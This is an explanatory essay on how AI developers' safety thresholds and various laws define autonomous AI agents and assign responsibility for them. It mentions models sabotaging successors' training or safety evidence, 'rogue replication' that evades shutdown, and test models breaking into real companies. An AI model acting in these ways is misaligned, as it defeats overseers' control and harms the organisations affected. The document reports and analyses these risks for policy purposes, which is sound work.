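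The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 on economic grounds that a firm whose system acts by itself will beat a firm whose system waits for a person, at least where speed or volume matters. Gwern added that agents are better at the tool's own job, because a system that can choose which experiment to run, which page to read or which calculation to spend time on will learn more than one that passively receives data. On this view, even a company that only wants good answers has a reason to build an agent.

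The market has largely gone as Gwern predicted. Adding a tool for sending mail and an instruction to use it would be enough to turn version B into something like version C. But the argument is about incentives, and laws change incentives. Commercial pressure also favours cheap aircraft maintenance, and regulators still require inspections.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and several colleagues revived the idea with a design they call Scientist AI. One part would form theories that explain what it observes. A second part would answer questions by weighing those theories, and give each answer a probability. The system would be trained to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people. Bengio and colleagues regard rewarding a model for imitating or pleasing people as a likely source of unwanted goals.

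They want to use the Scientist AI partly as a guard. Before an ordinary agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action is to cause serious harm, and the harness would block the action if the estimate were above a set limit. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 and the estimate for version D's next email were 1 in 200, the harness would block the email.

The guard works only if its probabilities are accurate for rare events, where there is little data to check them against. It also leaves an agent in place. Anyone with access to the Scientist AI could write a short program that repeatedly queries it for the email that would most please a client and sends that email. The program and the model together would be an agent, even though the model had no goals. Bengio and colleagues can answer that this is still an improvement, since any goal would be one that a person had written down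 and could change. Their proposal addresses models that acquire bad goals in training, so other measures are needed to deal with people who supply bad goals.

In 2025, Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as people give up control. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems.

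Their scale runs from models that merely process text to systems that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so whether they belong at the top of the scale depends on which limits count, and someone has to decide that. The claim that risk grows with autonomy also fits some deployments badly, since the most autonomous agents in Anthropic's data were mostly doing harmless monitoring. The claim holds up better when comparing systems that do the same job. Among systems that watch for missiles, for example, the one that can launch without a human check is plainly the most dangerous.

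### Where the developers draw their lines

The companies that develop the strongest models build agents and set capability thresholds, and have accepted neither the tool proposal nor the ban. A capability threshold is an ability that requires a developer to apply stated safeguards once a model has it or the developer expects a model to have it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It requires that people rely heavily on the system, and that the system has extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together these must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage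 that raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

The fourth threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

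"Double" here means making as much progress in one year as two years would have brought before. Suppose a company normally triples the computing power it uses each year and also makes its methods three times as efficient. Together, these multiply to a 9-fold gain per year. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company at double speed would make an 81-fold gain in one year.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. All three companies revise their policies often, so the table compares versions from different dates.

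| Developer | Threshold for AI research | Autonomy and misalignment | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace its research staff, or progress doubles because of AI | Reliance, access and moderate autonomy that make catastrophic sabotage plausible | Public risk reports, closer monitoring of internal AI work, security projects |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": like giving each researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": full automation, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for months | Long-range autonomy and self-replication are subjects for research, with no binding threshold | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
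| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI substantially speeds up progress, or could do the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost | Enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, that Google cannot rule out a loss of human control | Tighter security for the model, and a reviewed safety argument before wide use |

OpenAI's critical threshold is much harder to reach than Anthropic's. It requires a fivefold acceleration in the production of new model generations, while Anthropic's requires a doubling of the pace of progress. However, reaching OpenAI's threshold has greater consequences.

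Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, reasoning that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It commits to delaying development after crossing the research threshold only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if there is strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk. The delay would last only as long as its safeguards require. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

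The collective-action problem is real, but under the new policy, crossing a threshold has milder consequences for the developer. The certain consequences are mostly disclosure and internal work. For example, Anthropic has said it will log all critical AI development activity, have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and publish risk reports that at least one independent party reviews.

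### Why self-replication dropped out

In early versions of these policies, the clearest test of dangerous autonomy was whether a model could copy itself to new machines and pay for them. All three companies have since stopped using that test as an automatic trigger. Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint for further evaluation in October 2024. It explained that it had adopted the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that those abilities, at the level first considered, did not require its stricter safeguards. Anthropic's current policy sets no threshold for self-replication.

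It is much easier for an AI system to copy a file to a rented server than to keep itself running there. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated "rogue replication" as the ability to acquire resources, maintain them and evade shutdown. A rogue agent would have to earn money and avoid fraud investigators and the police. METR thought this very unlikely within six months, partly because agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made disastrous mistakes when they stocked a vending machine or organized a party.

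In the same evaluation, METR named a second danger, AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. If checking the model's work takes a researcher at least a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, the overall speed-up cannot exceed tenfold, however fast the model works. METR therefore expected a tenfold speed-up to require nearly full automation of engineering, with minimal oversight.

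### Has Anthropic crossed its research threshold?

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that it was getting harder to be confident and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed that month's risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions about their own work inaccurately.

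Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July. The July version settled a case that the earlier wording had left open, in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI brings it back to the old rate. AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because there is no sign yet that progress will run away. Anthropic said it was trying to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this had proved difficult to define.

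In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone who read only the public statement would have guessed that Anthropic was well below the threshold of 2.

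METR published its own findings on 5 November after eleven weeks of work, which Lorica (2026) summarizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's staff studied computing budgets, staff surveys and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain the speedup. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

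The figure of 2 is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, the kind on which AI has improved fastest. The evidence for a marked acceleration is good, but it does not establish whether the true value is above or below 2.

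In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and concludes from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, did not see the redacted material and wrote in a personal capacity. The essay also explains why a doubling of progress would be a bigger change than it sounds.

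Take the company whose computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year. To reach an 81-fold gain while computing power still only triples, it must make its methods 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of normal improvement in one. Research on methods needs both people and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

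If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, which rises to about 10 when adjusted because the easy discoveries are made first. That would put Anthropic at about the level METR had named as a danger a year earlier.

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, but this only weakly confirms the result, because METR's criticism of the February survey applies to such self-reports too. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If researchers' work had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate would take about 5 times as much work, and with an exponent of 0.3 it would take about 39 times as much.

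Five days after METR's publication, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a prospectus, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before it sells shares to the public. In an earlier draft, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the new version, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic bases its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had written of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain".

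Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this with the words "observe or expect". There is a good case for acting on expectation. Anthropic measures its baseline over at least three generations of models, and a company that waited that long to confirm that its pace had doubled would be developing at double speed in the meantime.

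The drawback is that some safeguards require more than an expectation that models will cross the threshold. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. If only future models meet that threshold, it is unclear whether any existing model triggers this requirement.

### Why the thresholds follow consequences

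None of these companies has a threshold that a model crosses just by being an agent. Version E has the most agency of the five mailbox assistants, but in an ordinary office it would cross none of Anthropic's thresholds, because the greatest harm it could do is ruin the firm. The same model and harness could cross the misalignment threshold at an AI company if staff relied on it to train the next model and let it alter the safety tests.

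A system with no agency could cross the research threshold. If a Scientist AI answered researchers' questions so well that progress doubled and would probably keep accelerating, Anthropic's policy would treat that speedup the same as one produced by a thousand autonomous agents. The difference hardly matters to an outsider worried about how fast AI is changing.

Basing thresholds on consequences also lets developers avoid some arguments about whether a system has goals. Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on whether a system could carry out sabotage if something directed it to, "either deliberately or inadvertently". Anthropic uses evidence about the model's tendencies later, when it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

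The drawback is that outsiders can check very little. Anyone in the office can find out whether version D runs on a timer, but measuring whether research has doubled in speed requires access to the company's unreleased models and computing budgets, as well as a defensible baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A government that wrote the same threshold into law would need the power to see the redacted evidence.

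## Where did the law draw lines around automatic action before AI agents?

Before AI agents, legislatures had already written rules for automatic action in contracts, decisions about people, cars, weapons and share trading. Most of these rules depend on facts an inspector can check, such as whether a person looked at an order before it went out, and none depends on whether a machine has beliefs or experiences.

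### Contracts that nobody read

A contract needs two parties who agree to it. By the 1990s, one firm's computer could order stock from another's without anyone reviewing the order, and it was unclear whether this counted as agreement. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that American states can adopt, settled the question. Its term "electronic agent" covers any program used independently to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual", in the North Dakota wording reproduced by Counsel Stack. Two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", according to the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

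A firm therefore can't get out of a purchase merely by showing that no employee knew about it. The program is not a party to the contract, and the drafters' official comment describes it as a tool of whoever uses it. In the same comment, the drafters anticipated programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and changing their own instructions, and they left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

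The act is less helpful when the program makes a bad deal. A person who mistypes an order on a website can sometimes cancel it if the site gave them no chance to correct the error. An office whose program orders 400 chairs instead of 40 has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

### Decisions about people

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, goes much further by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

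An organization may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

The word "solely" left room for argument, as a German credit case showed. A bank refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor rating. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. The agency explained its method in general terms, kept the weightings secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also pointed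 out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would have no duty to say.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which organizations may automate decisions. It would also let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The campaign group Liberties objects, citing the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk scores. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional deal on the package's AI provisions on 7 May 2026. The GDPR changes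 moved more slowly, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, was still a compromise draft for the member states to discuss.

### The person in the driver's seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates cars that help a driver from cars that replace one. Under the definition quoted in SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road should fail this test. Two cars that steer equally well could therefore be classified differently. The test depends on how the maker intended the feature to work, so a car that needs watching does not become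 self-driving when its driver dozes off.

The car must also be able to travel safely and legally. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the official notes, explains that "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. An infraction is anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty if a person did it. The test does not require anyone to determine whether the car intended to commit one.

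Once an authorized feature is on, the person in the seat becomes the "user-in-charge", someone who could take control but is not doing so. The user commits no offence if the car speeds. The company that obtained the authorization answers to the regulator for how the car drives, while the user remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals that the user must take over, the user becomes responsible for the driving again when the warning period ends. None of these rules are in force yet, and the government has been aiming to bring them in during the second half of 2027.

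### Who chose the target?

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. Its software may find and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

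A missile that an operator fires at a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the formation counts as a specific group. The same missile would be autonomous if it were sent to hunt for any tank of a certain model, since a model does not count as a specific group.

Three senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it before the military puts it into use. The directive exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. In such attacks, a person may not have time to choose each target, and the targets are objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the department to limit these waivers. It also cites a 2019 statement that no weapon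 had yet needed the senior review, seven years after the first version of the directive.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, corrects Pentagon officials and world leaders on this point.

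According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it remains unclear what makes a level "appropriate". In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft bill that would write the review process into law and require both ways for operators to intervene and records of how a weapon selects its targets. The same month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) recommends keeping the existing categories but updating them, because people routinely confuse them.

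### Orders faster than a trader can read

In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent unintended orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Two years later, the EU adopted rules for trading software in the MiFID II directive. They cover trading in which an algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders", such as whether to place an order, when, and at what price, "with limited or no human intervention". They exclude systems that only pass orders on to an exchange.

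A firm that trades this way must notify its regulator, test its algorithms, set limits on orders and keep records. Supplementary rules require a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders at once, and alerts within five seconds of a problem. The algorithm can be simple. A short program that sells a share whenever its price falls below £10 would qualify, even though it uses no machine learning.

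### What the lines have in common

| Law | What the person is not doing | Where the rule applies | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Reviewing the program's action | Electronic contracts and records | The contract can be valid although nobody saw it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Taking a real part in the decision | Decisions with serious effects on a person | The person gains rights against the organization |
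| Automated Vehicles Act | Monitoring, ready to take over | Cars on public roads | Liability for the driving moves away from the user |
| Directive 3000.09 | Selecting the particular target | Weapons | Senior officials must approve the weapon twice |
| MiFID II | Intervening to more than a limited extent | Orders for shares and other financial instruments | The firm must notify, test, limit and be able to stop |

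Most of these lines depend on both a missing human role and high stakes, so they exclude thermostats, whereas philosophers had to add learning or initiative to their definitions to do so. A thermostat runs without human review or monitoring, but it isn't used to form contracts or deny loans. The weapon most like a thermostat is a landmine, which explodes in response to pressure and needs no operator once it is laid. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines by listing them as an exception.

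Ability matters much less. Of the five, only the car law requires a system to perform its task well before it counts as autonomous. A trading algorithm that performs badly still counts as an algorithm, and a purchasing program that always overpays can still bind its owner.

Laws differ in whether human supervision affects how a system is classified. A car that needs someone to watch it constantly, ready to switch it off, is not self-driving, even if that person makes none of its choices. A weapon that picks its own targets is still autonomous under the same supervision, because the Pentagon's directive explicitly includes weapons whose operators can override them. Both rules make sense for their purposes, since an attentive driver can usually brake in time, while the Pentagon wants its officials to examine a weapon before anyone has to stop it.

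### Which side of the lines are C and D on?

Suppose a user tells version C of the mailbox assistant to arrange a meeting with Maria and two suppliers. That night, C hires a room for an evening through a hotel's booking software. Under American contract law, the office is probably bound by the booking, even though nobody there has seen it. If version D accepts a supplier's offer at seven in the morning, the office is bound in the same way. An approval button would make little difference, because a purchase approved by a person is an ordinary contract.

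Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply to C's meeting, since the date of a lunch rarely has a serious effect on anyone. But a job applicant could invoke it if D, working only in the inbox, turned them down. If D instead decided that the application needed no reply, the effect on the applicant would be much the same, although a lawyer could argue about whether silence is a decision. After the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 might apply even if D only ranked the applications and a manager always interviewed the top five.

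C and D don't drive cars, fire missiles or trade shares, but the triggers in those laws can still be used to compare them. The car test's monitoring condition would treat them alike, because nobody is watching either of them with a view to immediate intervention. The trading rule would also treat them alike, because both determine the timing and content of what they send. The weapons directive separates them, because C writes to people its user named, while D works out for itself who should hear from the office. In the directive's terms, "Maria and these two suppliers" is a specific group, and "anyone whose message needs action" is a general class.

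The autonomy scales did not capture this distinction, so C and D received the same grades. The office can use it by letting D answer a fixed list of correspondents and requiring a person to approve anyone new.

### Reviews in name only

When a legal line depends on human involvement, an organization can try to avoid crossing it by giving a person almost nothing to do. A bank might have a clerk sign every refusal that its software recommends, then claim that no decision was solely automated. Guidelines from European data protection authorities reject this claim unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and the review is more than "just a token gesture". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had removed drivers from its app after automated fraud checks. The court was not persuaded that the human involvement had been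 much more than symbolic. The UK amended its version of the GDPR in 2025 to define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

It is harder to check whether a person's involvement was "meaningful" than whether a decision was "solely" automated. A log can show that a clerk approved a refusal, but not whether the clerk thought about it. Even reviewers with full authority can stop paying attention, as Anthropic found when most of its testers approved an obviously dangerous command. A regulator could have the bank's clerks decide a sample of applications before they see the software's recommendation. If they refuse 15 in 100 on their own, but 30 in 100 once they see that the software would refuse 30, the recommendation is strongly influencing their decisions.

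The weapons directive is open to the same problem. A system that finds and ranks targets counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects them, but the definition sets no minimum time for the operator to consider each one. If the operator accepts every suggestion within seconds, the system could still be exempt from the senior review, even though the software in effect chooses what to attack.

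Organizations' incentives depend on what the law does once a system counts as autonomous. Article 22 and the weapons directive impose burdens on such systems, so organizations have a reason to add a person to the process. The car law relieves the user of liability, so companies are tempted to exaggerate how autonomous a car is. Slaughter and May warn companies not to mislead customers about what their vehicles can do, and the car law creates offences for marketing that could confuse people about this.

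MiFID II deals with token human review most directly. Its definition of algorithmic trading includes trading with "limited" human intervention, and under a supplementary regulation, intervention is limited whenever an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. The rules would therefore still cover a firm whose trader clicks "approve" on each order if an algorithm had chosen the price. The drawback is that the definition is very broad. It covers a program that only spreads one large purchase over an afternoon as well as one that decides by itself what to buy.

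## How do new rules define AI agents, and who answers for what they do?

The European trading rules cover a program if it chooses the price or timing of an order, whether or not anyone would call it an agent. Governments writing rules for AI agents have to decide whether to base them on what a program does in the same way. China has defined agents in an official document, the European Union has left the word out of its AI law, and British regulators have suggested a non-binding definition. None of them makes the agent itself legally responsible for harm, so a victim has to find a person or company to sue.

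### China sorts decisions as well as systems

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and two other government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on AI agents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, an agent is an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out actions autonomously. The definition sets no minimum for any of the five abilities. Version C of the mailbox assistant has all five, because it reads replies, remembers what it offered, picks a time, writes to people and books the room. Version B reads and decides, but the only actions it carries out are its own searches.

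The Opinions also classify decisions, which is more original. They call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's own decisions and the final say over them. For example, an office could reserve hiring for its manager, let D propose refunds for approval, and let it answer questions about opening hours by itself. D would then have a different degree of autonomy for each task, which a single grade for the whole system cannot record.

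The Opinions do not settle which decisions belong where. Geopolitechs lists some of the questions regulators may face, such as whether an agent can make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans. The user's final say is also hard to guarantee once an email has gone out. At that point, it can only mean the power to stop D, correct the mistake, or narrow what D may do next time.

The Opinions regulate agents differently depending on where they are used. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where agents may operate, and may require companies to file details, test their products and recall faulty ones. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Version D would therefore face much lighter supervision in an ordinary office than in a hospital.

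The Opinions are best read as policy rather than binding law. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), on the central government's website, calls them "implementation guidelines". In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official describes them as a measure for carrying out the State Council's "AI+" plan, which aims for over 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. The part on safety tells officials to research, explore and encourage, and sets no penalties. The measures for sensitive sectors must follow existing laws and regulations. But the bodies that issued the Opinions also write binding rules, so companies can reasonably expect some of the guidance to become compulsory.

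### How little autonomy the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to "AI systems", which it defines partly as systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how much autonomy is enough. A system that works only under full manual control has too little, but one that needs a person to supply every input can have enough, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. Version A has enough autonomy because the user types the request but not the reply. Most of the definitions from computer science and philosophy exclude this kind of chatbot because it never starts anything.

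A second condition, inference, excludes far more software. The system must work out how to produce its outputs, either by learning from data or by reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. Software that only follows rules written entirely by people does not qualify. The Act therefore covers version A, which only drafts, but not the rigid script that pays refunds overnight with nobody watching. The EU's minimum separates AI from ordinary software, but it does not separate actors from tools.

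The European Commission's current guidance, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, does not give agents a separate category. The Commission considers them already covered by the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models. It loosely describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment, and gives "function calls", a model's requests to use a tool, as an example. Even version B might be an agent by that description, since it calls a function to search the calendar. Whether it counts as one makes no difference under the Act, because B is an AI system either way.

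Autonomy matters more once the Act covers a system. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", the potential to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. According to its guidance, a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess the risks from the models' autonomous capabilities and use in agents.

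Anthropic's research uses the word differently, treating autonomy as a feature of a deployment. The same model could run both version A, which does nothing unasked, and version E, which spends money. A designation covers the model in both versions, so the Commission has to judge what the model could do with a suitable harness, regardless of the office's settings.

The Act's high-risk rules, by contrast, depend on what people use the system for. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Nannini and colleagues argue that the existing rules address agents in principle, but that agents make particular risks worse by choosing tools, planning over many steps, acting on their surroundings and adapting along the way. Companies therefore have to work out what a duty such as human oversight requires for a system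 that may carry out a task differently each time.

The obligations arrive in stages:

| Applies from | Rules that can affect an agent |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | People must know that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment |
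| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

The last two dates were originally 16 and 12 months earlier. The European Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies need were late. Until the Act's high-risk rules take effect, a company that uses an agent to reject job applicants doesn't have to follow those rules, though other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

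The disclosure rule already affects version C. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, explains that the notice must come at the start of the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI. C's first email to Maria should therefore tell her that software wrote it. An agent that talks only to another machine is exempt. C often cannot determine whether a person reads a supplier's inbox, so the safe course is to include the notice every time.

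The 2026 test incidents, in which models broke into real companies, have raised a harder question about what the Act covers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, while lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as the first test of the Act's enforcement. The Act exempts research and testing before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A simulation mistakenly connected to the internet does not clearly fit either category.

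The Commission regards its thinking on agents as preliminary. In April 2026 its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said agents were "mainly" general-purpose AI systems for the purposes of the Act, while the AI Office was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). In November, two of the Commission's advisory groups recommended stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse (DG Humana, *When advisers say AI must protect human agency*, 2026). Their recommendations would cover an agent that deletes records without approval, even if its field of work were not on the high-risk list.

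### British regulators rely on existing law

Britain has no general AI statute. Four regulators, covering competition and consumers, finance, data protection, and communications, coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), which does not represent policy, defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". An agent uses the information it finds to plan and act in a loop to complete a task with several steps. Searching the web is not enough, since many ordinary assistants can do that. An agent need not contain a language model.

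The paper describes five levels of autonomy. A "tool" does only what the user asks at that moment, and an "assistant" plans a few steps but leaves the execution to the user. An "operator" completes a limited job after the user authorizes it. A "collaborator" can start and coordinate work without constant prompts, and an "autonomous actor" manages resources and improves itself with little human help. Versions A to D fit the first four levels in order, and E comes closest to the fifth. Unlike the three scales applied earlier to the mailbox assistant, this one separates C from D, because its levels depend partly on who starts the work.

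In March 2026, the DRCF considered collaborators mostly theoretical. That view was probably already out of date, because at the end of 2025 Staufer and colleagues had found business products that an incoming email could start with nobody present.

The DRCF states that autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance", so an organization that uses a higher-level agent keeps all its duties. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement the DRCF regulators published on 30 October, covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what it expects of firms that launch such products.

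The first large test came on 24 November, when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. The consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had issued guidance on 9 March for businesses that use agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). In its statement on the launch, the CMA (2026) says suppliers must tell people what giving an agent more access or autonomy could mean, and must make both easy to control. The terms and conditions must not "contain surprises" about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta made its terms fairer after the CMA intervened.

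The CMA did not need a legal definition of an agent to do this, because the rules on misleading claims and unfair terms apply to any product. But consumer law protects the person who signs up for the agent. If Muse sent a plumber a false complaint, the plumber would need a different legal claim because he would not be Meta's customer. The office that runs version D is a business, so it could not rely on consumer rights against its software supplier either.

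### Voluntary standards in Singapore and the United States

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It describes agents as systems that plan over several steps and take actions to reach a user's goal. It recommends that organizations limit an agent's tools, data and freedom to decide before deploying it, make named people accountable, add technical controls such as testing and monitoring, and teach users what they remain responsible for. It also recommends that people approve important actions, such as irreversible ones, but warns that approvers may come to trust the system too much.

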